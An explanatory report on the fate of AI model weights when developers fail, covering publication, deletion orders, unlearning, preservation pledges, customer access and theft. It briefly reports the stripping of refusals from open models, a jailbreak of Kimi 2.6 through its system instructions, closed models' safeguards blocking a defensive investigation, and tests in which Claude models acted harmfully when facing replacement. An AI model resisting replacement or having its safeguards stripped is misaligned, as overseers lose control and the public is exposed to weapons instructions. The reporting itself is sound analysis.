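None of the alternatives is a complete archive of open-weight models. ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, hosts many, but it is also a commercial site. Software Heritage, a nonprofit project, preserves public source code and could keep a program like OpenMoxie, but it isn't designed for weights that take up hundreds of gigabytes. Universities and individual users also keep copies, often without publishing a list.

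Storage is cheap, but distribution is not. Suppose a cloud provider charges two cents a month to store a gigabyte and nine cents to send one to somebody else. For a model of 1,100 gigabytes, about the size of Large 4, the costs are:

Storage: 1,100 × $0.02 = $22 a month

Each download: 1,100 × $0.09 = $99

A thousand downloads would cost $99,000. Peer-to-peer sharing, in which users send parts of the file to one another, would avoid most of that bill, but it works only while enough people keep the file available. A library or university could more easily afford to preserve a failed company's model than to distribute it to everyone.

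### Is publication a good way to save a model?

Publishing weights or code can keep a useful product working after its maker has failed. This can matter a lot to users. Families, for example, were upset at losing Moxie, a robot that their children talked to. Publication also lets researchers study the model and repeat earlier experiments on it. If nobody wants to buy the model, publishing it may save years of work from being lost.

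Open weights can also help people defend themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. The models' safeguards flagged the analysis as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged the risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

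The main argument against publication is that nobody can supervise how people use a model once it is public. CBS News reported that Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and had banned and reported their accounts. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on systems it oversees. The developer of a published model can't monitor or ban people who run copies on their own machines.

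Users can also remove a published model's trained refusals, a process known as "abliteration". Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" when CBS News checked. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, claims that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, which is hard to verify. The 8,000 results are a tiny share of the models on the site, but many of the others are small, specialised or copies of one another. It is sensible to assume that someone will remove the refusals from a popular general-purpose model.

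Mindgard also tested Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. By changing the model's system instructions, Mindgard's researchers got it to produce recipes for chemical weapons and instructions for making bombs. The test took a week, and Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard's warning. This is limited evidence against open weights, because people can trick closed models too, Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, and the news report doesn't say whether the recipes would have worked. But the developer of a closed model can block the method for everyone once it finds out. The developer of an open-weight model can't, and if it were bankrupt, it couldn't publish a corrected version either.

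How much a release would add to these dangers depends on what is already public. Mozilla estimates that open models take about 4.4 months to catch up with closed ones on the length of task they can complete. If a failed company's model is a year old, better ones are probably available for free, so publishing it would give attackers and most users little, although researchers might still value it as a historical record. Releasing a model close to the frontier could give everyone abilities that no public model yet had. A specialised model can also be dangerous if it is behind the frontier in general but unusually good at, say, designing viruses.

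A failing company is poorly equipped to judge these risks because the people who could test the model may already have left. The trustee can decide about the code first and the weights later. Publishing only the application code could keep a product like Moxie working while the weights stay private until someone qualified has tested them.

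## When are models deleted or shelved, and can anyone check?

If nobody buys or publishes a failed company's weights, the files are either deleted or stored. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because a company that switches off a model normally doesn't have to disclose what it did with the files. There is also no public register of retired models, so nobody can say with confidence which outcome is more common.

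### How a model drops out of use

Some companies delete a model deliberately, perhaps to limit a privacy or copyright dispute, or because a contract requires them to destroy a customer's data and anything made from it. A company that owes money is less free to do this because its creditors have an interest in anything it could sell.

Weights can be deleted through neglect when a company stops paying its cloud provider. Storing them is cheap, but they often sit in the same account as the computing, which can cost millions of dollars a month. A company that can't pay for the computing may lose the weights too. Filing for bankruptcy gives a company some protection that it wouldn't have if it simply closed. The filing triggers the automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits and collection efforts and generally prevents a provider from closing an account over debts from before the filing. The company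 still has to pay for whatever it uses afterward.

A new owner may also store a model without using it or mentioning it again. To outsiders, this looks the same as deletion, because the service goes offline either way. Inflection 2.5 and the models Character.AI trained before its Google deal could be stored like this. Storage is probably more common than deliberate deletion, since keeping a file costs little and deleting it is final, but this is a guess based on incentives.

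### The FTC's deletion orders

Most public evidence about deletion comes from cases in which a regulator ordered it. A deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy a model, usually because of how the company obtained the training data. The FTC, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, has obtained several such orders.

Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition that it sold to businesses under a different name, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about this and had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 and agreed to destroy the models it had developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called that requirement an "important course correction"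 from earlier settlements.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-management app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The Justice Department accused WW and Kurbo of illegally collecting the children's personal and health information, and the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million. The FTC reported that a court approved the settlement in March 2022. The settlement included the first deletion order in a case under the US children's online privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

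The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Two outside companies helped it build its database of face images. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers as a result. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years and to destroy what it had made from the face images.

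The terms below come from the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Rite Aid, and the law firm Wiley's newsletter article *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), which quotes the WW order.

| Company | Models it had to destroy | Deadline | Proof |
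|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Any developed even partly with biometric data from Ever's users | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW and Kurbo | Any developed even partly with data collected from children through Kurbo | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | Any derived even partly from the customer images | 45 days | Sworn statement, plus a demand for written confirmation from outside recipients |

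Because of the words "even partly", a company couldn't save a model by showing that most of its training data was lawful. But *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) describes a possible way around these orders. The FTC's deletion cases have depended on people not having consented to the use of their data. A developer could use that data to generate artificial examples and train a new model on those, which would make the connection to anyone's consent harder to trace. Rite Aid's order covers models and also data "derived" from the images, so it would probably cover artificial examples, but the wording of Everalbum's order is more open to dispute.

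Everalbum's compliance is the easiest to follow, because its report to the FTC is public. The company, by then renamed Paravision, filed the report in 2022. It addressed deletion in a single sentence, saying that it had sent the required confirmations on time. It also reported that it had closed the Ever app in September 2020 and that the products it now sold used other images, including public datasets and photos of consenting employees. The order didn't require an independent inspector to search the company's systems. The FTC could demand records and further sworn reports, interview willing employees and pose as a customer. These powers are useful when somebody suspects a false statement, but they are unlikely to uncover a forgotten backup.

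The order also let Everalbum keep material it needed to preserve for other legal reasons, such as evidence in a lawsuit. Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then delete it within 30 days after the obligation ended. This exception could matter a lot for a company like Character.AI, because families suing over harm to children may need the models that produced the conversations. A deletion order could therefore leave copies until the lawsuits finish.

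After Everalbum, the FTC's orders against the camera maker Ring in 2023 and the security-software company Avast in 2024 also covered algorithms made from improperly used data. None of these orders concerned a large general-purpose model. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could force a company to destroy a model.

### Copyright owners' demands for destruction

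Copyright owners have asked for the destruction of much larger models. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its work. The newspaper relied on section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, which allows but does not require a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. If millions of people use a model, a judge would probably hesitate to order its destruction over a small part of its training data.

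Courts also haven't settled whether weights are copies of the works used in training. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an "infringing copy" because they didn't store the pictures used in training. Both were first-instance rulings, and they concerned different models and different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A developer would still find it hard to predict which approach another court would take.

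Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that remedies should sometimes apply to the model itself. They reason that a developer who copies works without permission infringes at that moment, and nothing it later does to the model can undo this. If deleting the source files is the only penalty, the developer keeps the abilities it gained from them, which they compare to letting a thief return the goods but keep the profit.

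This argument assumes that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which US courts have not generally accepted. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but the settlement didn't require it to destroy any models. This suggests that authors will often accept money instead of deletion. A bankrupt developer has much less money to offer, so its opponents may press harder for the model's destruction.

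### What bankruptcy changes

Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code lets government agencies continue cases that enforce their "police or regulatory power" despite the automatic stay. Rite Aid filed for Chapter 11 in October 2023, about two months before it settled with the FTC. It agreed to a settlement order stating that the FTC's case fell within this exception, so the court didn't have to resolve a dispute about it. The company still needed the bankruptcy court's approval to settle.

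The exception lets a regulator make a bankrupt company start or stop doing something, but not collect a fine ahead of other creditors. The order against Rite Aid therefore left the company free to distribute its assets under the bankruptcy court's supervision. A private copyright owner can't use the exception, so it would have to ask the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay before continuing its lawsuit, or wait until the bankruptcy ended.

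An order is also harder to enforce when the company has few people left. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy algorithms made from Facebook users' data. The company had filed for bankruptcy the year before and didn't contest the case. Rite Aid's settlement called for annual certifications from its chief executive, but the company filed for bankruptcy again in 2025 and closed its last stores.

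Whether an order binds a buyer is less clear. Both the Everalbum and Rite Aid orders apply to the company's "successors and assigns", which a regulator would read as including anyone who bought the model. The buyer would reply that it bought the model "free and clear" of earlier claims. It could cite a 2003 Third Circuit ruling that the buyer of the airline TWA took its assets free of employment-discrimination claims, including claims by a federal agency. Third Circuit rulings bind the Delaware bankruptcy court.

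The regulator has a good argument that a deletion order is different from the TWA claims. Those claims were about what the old airline had done to its employees, who could be paid a share of the money available to creditors. A deletion order applies to a model that the buyer now has and may keep using. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court let a bankrupt polluter escape a clean-up obligation that had turned into a demand for money, but added that anyone in possession of the site still had to obey environmental law. A judge could treat an unlawfully trained model the same way. The outcome would probably depend on the wording of the deletion order and the sale order, and on whether the regulator had objected before the sale.

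A regulator therefore has a strong reason to get an order before the auction, so that the company has to destroy the model instead of selling it. After the sale, the regulator may need a new case against the buyer. The Everalbum order required the company to notify the FTC within 14 days of a bankruptcy filing, but 14 days is a significant part of a case as fast as Character.AI's.

Copies held by other companies are another problem. The FTC required Rite Aid to identify everyone outside government who had received the images or anything derived from them, tell them to delete the material, ask for written confirmation, and pass their replies to the FTC. This produces a useful list of who has copies, but a recipient with its own licence might refuse to delete them, and the regulator would then have to pursue that recipient separately.

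### Why removing data doesn't delete the model

A company facing a deletion order might offer to remove the disputed data's influence and keep the rest of the model. Researchers call this machine unlearning. It is much harder than deleting a row from a database, because training spreads the effect of each example across many weights, and nobody can identify the weights that came from a particular photo or conversation.

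The most reliable method is to train the model again without the data. Let D be all the training data, F the part to forget, and M the original model:

M = Train(D)

Retrained model = Train(D without F)

F can't have influenced the retrained model, which never encountered it. But retraining a large model costs about as much as training it did the first time. Most unlearning methods therefore start from M and adjust its weights, aiming for something close to the retrained model:

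Unlearned model = Adjust(M, F) ≈ Train(D without F)

The problem is the approximation that the ≈ sign represents. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) explains that many of these methods approximate how much each example affected the model, and that the approximation becomes unreliable for large neural networks because their training is too complex for it. At best, such a method gives a probability that little of F's influence remains.

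Developers can make it easier to remove data from a model later if they plan for it. Achille and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, describe splitting the data into separate parts and training a small model on each. With 20 equal parts, removing one example means retraining one small model, which is about 5% of the work of full retraining. In one experiment they cite, removal took as little as 0.3% of that work. But the combined model was less accurate than one trained on all the data together, and the method saves no work if the disputed data is spread across all the parts. A company that didn't split its data from the beginning can't get this benefit after it fails.

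Even perfect removal may not achieve what a court or regulator wants. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, which might still draw something very like him by combining what it learned from other pictures and text. The same problem applies to safety. A developer can remove a particular paper about designing viruses from the training data, but can't list every document that helped the model learn general biology. Filters that block unwanted answers don't solve this, because they don't change the weights.

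Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that unlearning would be no defence to a copyright claim even if it worked perfectly. They propose that developers save frequent checkpoints, so that they can return to one made before the disputed data entered the model and resume training with lawful data. If Character.AI did adapt open-weight models, its new owner could apply a similar remedy by downloading the originals and repeating the fine-tuning without children's conversations, which would cost far less than training a large model from scratch. But a company that keeps more checkpoints would have more files to find if a regulator later ordered it to delete the model.

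Most failed companies would have neither the staff nor the money to do any of this. A trustee with an unlawfully trained model will usually have to choose between deleting it entirely and selling it with the problem unresolved.

### Can anyone prove that every copy is gone?

One surviving copy is enough to show that a company didn't delete its model. To show that it did, someone has to account for every place a copy might be. Suppose a company made 20 copies of its weights, and the people deleting them have a 99% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that they find all 20 is:

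0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

That leaves an 18% chance that at least one copy survives. With 50 copies, the chance rises to about 39%. The real chance could be higher or lower, since one missed storage account might contain several copies, but a careful search can easily miss a copy.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". The paper examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they needed to. One country might then have to convince a rival that it had destroyed a catastrophically dangerous model.

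Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves copies and checkpoints on many different chips. A developer could keep tamper-proof logs of them, but somebody might still extract the weights without being logged. In a side-channel attack, for example, an attacker works out what a chip is processing from physical signs such as its power use. The developer would find this easier than an outsider because it has the hardware. Barnett concludes that even complete logs wouldn't prove to a suspicious rival that no other copy exists.

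A country that can't confirm deletion can instead watch for anyone running the model. Barnett recommends monitoring the developer's computers and looking for signs that someone is transferring the weights elsewhere. But a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on only a few, which are much easier to hide. Someone may also have taken a copy before the monitoring begins. Barnett concludes that it is far safer not to train such a model.

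This conclusion comes from reasoning rather than an experiment, and it sets a very high standard of proof. A bankruptcy judge needs less certainty than a government would want from a military rival, and few people would attempt a side-channel attack to save an old customer-service chatbot. But accidental copies are a problem for every developer, and a company that is losing its staff will find them hard to deal with.

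A company could give a court better evidence of deletion than a promise. It could list its copies before the engineers leave, ask each engineer to swear that they kept none, and obtain deletion logs from its cloud providers. It could also encrypt every stored copy from the start. Destroying the only key would then make all of those copies unreadable, including forgotten backups. This wouldn't affect copies that somebody had already decrypted or that the company had never encrypted.

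An investigator who suspects that a supposedly deleted model is still in use can compare the suspect system's answers with records of the old model's answers. A close match over many unusual questions would be strong evidence, although someone could also have trained another model to imitate the original. The test can't detect weights that the new owner stores but never runs.

### Promises to keep old models

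Some developers have promised to keep their models. According to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, Anthropic announced on 4 November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, as well as those of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The commitment lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

Anthropic has promised to keep the model weights, but users may still lose access to the models. The company retires older models from its service because the cost and complexity of offering models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights costs far less and lets the company bring a model back later. Anthropic described the commitment as a small, low-cost first step.

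The company's other reasons concern the harm that retiring a model can do. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* mentions users who value a particular model, researchers who can no longer study it, and possible risks to safety and to the models' welfare. The safety concern comes from tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement. The welfare concern is that models might have morally important experiences or interests, which Anthropic treats as uncertain. The company also promised to interview each model before retirement and to keep a report alongside the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

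OpenAI has made a looser promise about one model. When it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians. He didn't say who would receive the drive or when.

Preservation is much easier to check than deletion. Anthropic could show that it still had a model by running it in front of an auditor, or by comparing the file's checksum with one recorded earlier. The announced commitment doesn't mention any such check, so for now outsiders have to trust the company.

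Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is weakest if the company fails. A company can survive legally after selling its main assets, so "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" might continue after someone else owned the weights. It is also unclear whether a buyer that merged Anthropic into its own business would have to keep the promise, or whether anyone could enforce it. A court's deletion order would override it.

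Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the commitment but criticises it for tying the models' survival to the company's. He proposes that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if it ceases to exist while they are still too dangerous to publish. The new custodian would need money and good security for an unknown number of years, and someone would have to decide when the weights were safe to release. Anthropic would also need to make the arrangement while it was still solvent.

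## Can customers keep using a model whose developer has failed?

A failed developer's customers may lose access to its model on the day the servers stop, even if the weights survive. Their options then depend mainly on whether they already have a working copy.

### What customers lose when the service stops

Larch, the hypothetical company that sells a model for reading insurance claims, could have three kinds of customers. A broker sends claims to Larch's servers and gets answers back. A hospital runs a licensed copy on its own machines. An insurer paid Larch to fine-tune a version on its past claims, but that version is stored on Larch's servers.

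| Customer | What stops | What the customer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Every request to the model | Its own instructions to the model and any answers it saved |
| Hospital | Updates, corrections and support | A working model, unless the software needs regular approval from Larch's servers |
| Insurer | Its own version as well as the standard one | The past claims it supplied, if it kept them |

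The insurer may be the most surprised, because it paid for its own model but never had the file. OpenAI's customers will soon face a milder form of this problem. The company will shut down GPT-5 and several other models on 11 December 2026, and fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Software that still requests the old models will get an error. Google planned to redirect requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones automatically from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Customers' software would keep running, but the answers, speed and cost would change.

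OpenAI gave six months' notice and recommended replacements, but switching can still be expensive. Suppose a business sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million back. At the prices TecAdmin lists, its monthly bill would be:

GPT-5 mini: 1,000 × $0.25 + 200 × $2.00 = $650

Recommended replacement: 1,000 × $1.00 + 200 × $5.00 = $2,000

Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost only $200, but the business would have to test whether it was good enough. A customer whose developer suddenly fails may have to do that testing while its own product is offline.

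### Builder.ai's customers

Builder.ai was a British company that built apps for other businesses. In May 2025 its lender, Viola Credit, seized $37 million from its accounts and left it with $5 million, Builder.ai's chief executive said in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). In a statement published by Silicon Canals, the company put the amount at more than $40 million and said it couldn't pay its staff. The seizure broke a repayment plan with Amazon's cloud business, to which Builder.ai owed $88 million in overdue bills. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025) reported that the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware in June.

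Builder.ai's customers were soon asking for their code. One commenter on the company's LinkedIn page asked how customers would get the code for finished apps they had paid for (The National, 2025). StartupTalky's *Builder.ai Bankruptcy* reports that an education startup complained that Builder.ai had dismissed everyone and nobody was left to hand over the startup's code. This is weak evidence, because the startup is unnamed and the story comes from its adviser. But former employees also had trouble finding anyone in charge. Two months after the US filing, the company still had no administrator in Britain (BusinessCloud, 2025), so British customers had nobody in that role locally to ask for help either.

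The number of customers who recovered their code isn't publicly known. Those whose contracts made them the owners had a good argument that the code didn't belong to the bankrupt estate. But they still needed a trustee who had the passwords and could find the right files, so a copy saved a month before the collapse would probably have been more useful than the contract.

These customers wanted application code rather than weights, but Larch's insurer would be in much the same position. It would at least have its past claims and could pay someone else to fine-tune another model on them.

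### How section 365(n) works

In 1985 a US appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a licence for a metal-coating process and so end its customer's right to use the process. Technology companies were alarmed, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If a bankrupt owner of intellectual property rejects a licence, the customer can now either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the licence period and any extension the contract entitles it to.

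If Larch rejected the hospital's licence, the hospital could therefore keep running its copy, but it would have to keep paying royalties without deducting its losses from them. It also couldn't make Larch provide updates or support, which may matter a lot if medical billing codes change every year.

Suppose the hospital pays $100,000 a year, and the contract allocates $70,000 to the licence and $30,000 to support. After rejection, the hospital would owe only the $70,000 and could spend the rest on an engineer. If the contract gives only a total price of $100,000, the hospital may owe all of it. In a 1994 case about a machine that sold french fries, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a licensee that kept its rights still had to pay the full licence fee, even though the bankrupt owner no longer had to perform its other duties.

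The hospital would probably keep its rights if Larch sold the model. Baker Donelson says that section 365(n) rights generally survive a section 363 sale. The hospital should still object to any sale order that seems to remove those rights. In 2003 the Seventh Circuit let a "free and clear" sale wipe out a tenant's comparable right to stay in a building after the tenant failed to object.

Section 365(n) covers only what the Bankruptcy Code defines as intellectual property, including patents, copyrights and trade secrets. Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights probably qualifies. But Morgan Lewis points out that the definition covers these only to the extent that other law protects them. If the weights lost their trade-secret status because Larch was careless with them, the hospital's claim under section 365(n) would be weaker. It could then fall back on the Supreme Court's *Mission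 Product* ruling that rejecting a contract doesn't revoke rights already granted.

The hospital also needs to check Larch's own licence for the base model. Larch can't give a customer more rights than it has, so the hospital can safely keep using its copy only if Larch had permission to pass on the base weights and that permission continues after Larch fails.

### Why a hosted service is harder to protect

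The broker paid to use a model on Larch's servers and never had permission to run the weights itself. Section 365(n) lets customers keep using intellectual property, but it doesn't force a bankrupt company to keep its servers running. Baker Donelson warns that a licence framed around "access services" may not qualify for that protection. *Mission Product* wouldn't help the broker much either, because a right to send requests is of no use once the servers are off.

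The insurer's position depends on its contract. Many AI contracts are what Morgan Lewis calls "hybrid arrangements", which combine intellectual property rights with hosting and data access. If the insurer's contract includes a licence to its fine-tuned weights and a right to receive a copy, section 365(n) requires the trustee to provide it if the insurer asks in writing. If the contract promises only access to the model, the insurer has little more protection than the broker. A customer paying for a fine-tuned model should therefore ask for the file when it signs, and preferably download each new version. Many developers will refuse, especially if the base model is secret.

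### How escrow works

Escrow is a compromise for customers who can't get the files immediately. The developer deposits the files with an independent agent, who releases them to the customer if agreed events occur. Software companies have done this with source code for decades. Baker Donelson recommends escrow for model weights too, and says it is becoming more popular as more AI suppliers fail.

The deposit has to contain everything a competent stranger would need to run the model. For Larch, that means the weights, the software that runs them, the safety classifiers and their settings, and the standing instructions that Larch gives the model. It should also include a list of the required hardware, exact versions of any outside software, and the licences for the base model. If Larch encrypted the files, the deposit has to include the key too.

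Larch should make a new deposit whenever it changes the model that customers use. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but an annual deposit could be 11 months out of date when the customer needs it. If Larch stores its fine-tuning separately from the base weights, it can deposit the base once and then send only the small fine-tuning file with each update.

The simplest way for an agent to check the deposit is to confirm that the listed files are there and that their checksums match Larch's. This shows that the files arrived undamaged, but not that they work. A better test is to install everything on clean machines without Larch's help, run a few hundred sample claims and compare the results with those from the live service. Small differences in wording are normal, since the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware, but a large drop in accuracy would suggest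 that something is missing.

A release event typically occurs when the developer goes out of business, stops providing the service for a set number of days, or rejects the contract in bankruptcy. The customer notifies the agent, who tells the developer and gives it a short time to object. If the developer objects, an arbitrator usually decides. This can take weeks, so a hospital or insurer would need another way to process claims in the meantime.

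Under US bankruptcy law, a failure to provide the service is a safer trigger for releasing a model's files to customers than a bankruptcy filing. Courts generally won't enforce a clause that ends a contract just because one side filed for bankruptcy, and a trustee might use this rule to challenge a release triggered by the filing alone. Section 365(n) forbids the trustee to interfere with a customer's contractual right to get the files from somebody else, such as an escrow agent, but it preserves only rights that existed before the filing. Careful lawyers therefore draft the contract to grant the licence when the customer signs, even though the customer can't use the files until their release.

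### Why the files may not be enough

A customer that receives only the weights has to write or adapt the software that runs them. If the public uses the model, the customer may not discover what the developer's separate filters were blocking until something goes wrong. One missing component can make the rest useless, as happened to Moxie owners who hadn't installed the final update.

Hardware is often the biggest cost. Suppose a released model is as large as Mistral Large 4 and needs eight GPUs, which rent for $4 an hour each. Keeping it available all month would cost:

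8 GPUs × 730 hours × $4 = $23,360

The business that paid $650 a month for GPT-5 mini would find this far too expensive. Hosted models are cheap because thousands of customers share the same machines. For most of those customers, switching to another developer makes much more sense than escrow. Escrow is more useful to a company that uses a small specialised model, or to one with enough work to keep eight GPUs busy.

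Some escrow agreements try to keep the original service running instead. The agent holds the passwords for the developer's cloud account and enough money to pay the bills for, say, 90 days. This would help the broker, who has no use for weights. Somebody has to set aside the money in advance, though, and a developer already short of cash will be reluctant to.

A developer with a frontier model has stronger reasons to refuse escrow. Every deposit creates another copy to protect, and few escrow agents are likely to have security as good as a leading laboratory's. A release could also give the weights to a customer with even weaker security. If hundreds of customers had the same clause, one bankruptcy could produce hundreds of unsupervised copies. The developer's creditors would object too, because a buyer would pay less for weights that so many others held.

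These are good reasons not to give frontier weights to ordinary customers. Releasing the weights to one well-secured cloud company, which would run the model for all customers, would avoid most of the problems. The developer would have to arrange this before it was in trouble, and customers would still depend on a single company.

### When a new owner is enough to end access

Customers can lose a model even when every company involved is solvent. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

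OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor because the contract gave it a limited time to do so after a change of control. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract after Elon Musk bought Twitter. It also said Cursor would get no future models. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which was the longest the contract provided for but less than half of what it gave users of GPT-5.

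The immediate damage would have been limited. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI directly. But this wouldn't have restored some of Cursor's most convenient features, which relied on access through Cursor itself, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026).

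The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model, which had especially worried OpenAI. OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but it hasn't said what they are or fully explained why it changed its mind.

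Section 365(n) would have been irrelevant, since OpenAI wasn't bankrupt and was exercising a right in its contract. Cursor's users kept the models because the two companies reached a deal that suited both. A small firm that buys a failed startup's product would have much less to offer a model supplier. Before bidding, the buyer should find out whether the supplier can cancel and how long it would take to move the product to another model.

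## Could weights be stolen, leaked or sold abroad during a collapse?

Model weights are probably less secure during a collapse, because a company that is losing staff and money is poorly placed to prevent theft or leaks. There is hardly any direct evidence of how often anyone takes advantage of this. A foreign buyer might also get the weights lawfully. The US government can block some of these sales, but in November 2026 it repealed the export control it had written for weights.

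### Why a collapse can weaken security

A failing company still needs people to read security alerts, install updates and close the accounts of departing staff. Good security engineers can find other jobs quickly, so they may be among the first to leave. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay about AI companies' defences, states that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If that is right, a company that takes a week to install an update is exposed for most of that week.

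Unpaid bills can add to the risk of theft. Companies often rent their monitoring software from one supplier and their storage from another, so if the monitoring stops first, the weights stay online with nobody watching them. Mass layoffs also leave many people with a grievance, and some of them may still have working passwords. An engineer might keep a copy out of pride in the work, with no plan to misuse it.

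A sale also brings in outsiders. Bidders can test a model without having its weights, but they may see documents that describe how the company stores and protects those weights. Bankers, lawyers and temporary contractors may need accounts on the company's systems. Contractors can be a weak point even at a rich company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The group reportedly used the model, which is different from copying its weights.

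Suppliers and customers may also hold copies, and their security doesn't depend on the failing company. But the company may have no one left to check whether they have deleted their copies when a contract ends.

A collapse can also make weights safer. A company that stops serving users can put an encrypted copy on an offline drive, where few thieves could reach it, and delete the rest. The danger is greatest while the company keeps its service running to attract a buyer, because the weights have to stay on working servers while the staff leave.

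### Has anyone stolen weights from a failing company?

There is no well-known case of someone stealing weights from an insolvent AI developer. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a small company might not notice a theft and would have little reason to announce one. Other kinds of companies have lost valuable data or money as they failed.

On 11 November 2022, the day the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, thieves began taking more than $400 million from it. US prosecutors later charged three people over a theft that matches this one, although the indictment didn't name FTX. They alleged that the group had taken over an employee's phone number to receive security codes. Anyone could see the money leave because cryptocurrency transactions are public. Someone who copied a model would leave the original in place, and the copying might be recorded only in logs that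 nobody was reading.

The Canadian computer retailer NCIX went bankrupt in 2017. The next year Travis Doering, a security consultant, reported finding its old servers for sale on Craigslist with unencrypted customer records still on them. The seller told him that NCIX's landlord had kept the equipment because of unpaid rent. An AI company's checkpoints could leak the same way if the company owned its servers and nobody wiped them.

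The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This seems to leave out at least one smaller case. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image tools, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories, and weights for its image generator soon circulated online. The finding is more convincing for the largest developers' models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists security lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026, including the exposure of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, but no loss of weights.

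In the best-known leak, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on the message board 4chan within about two weeks of Meta giving them to approved researchers in February 2023. That leak is now mainly of historical interest, because much better models have since become available for free. In January 2024 a compressed version of an older Mistral model also appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither developer was failing, and in both cases the weights apparently got out through people who had received them legitimately. For a company in trouble, who already has copies may therefore matter as much as its defences against hackers.

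### RAND's five security levels

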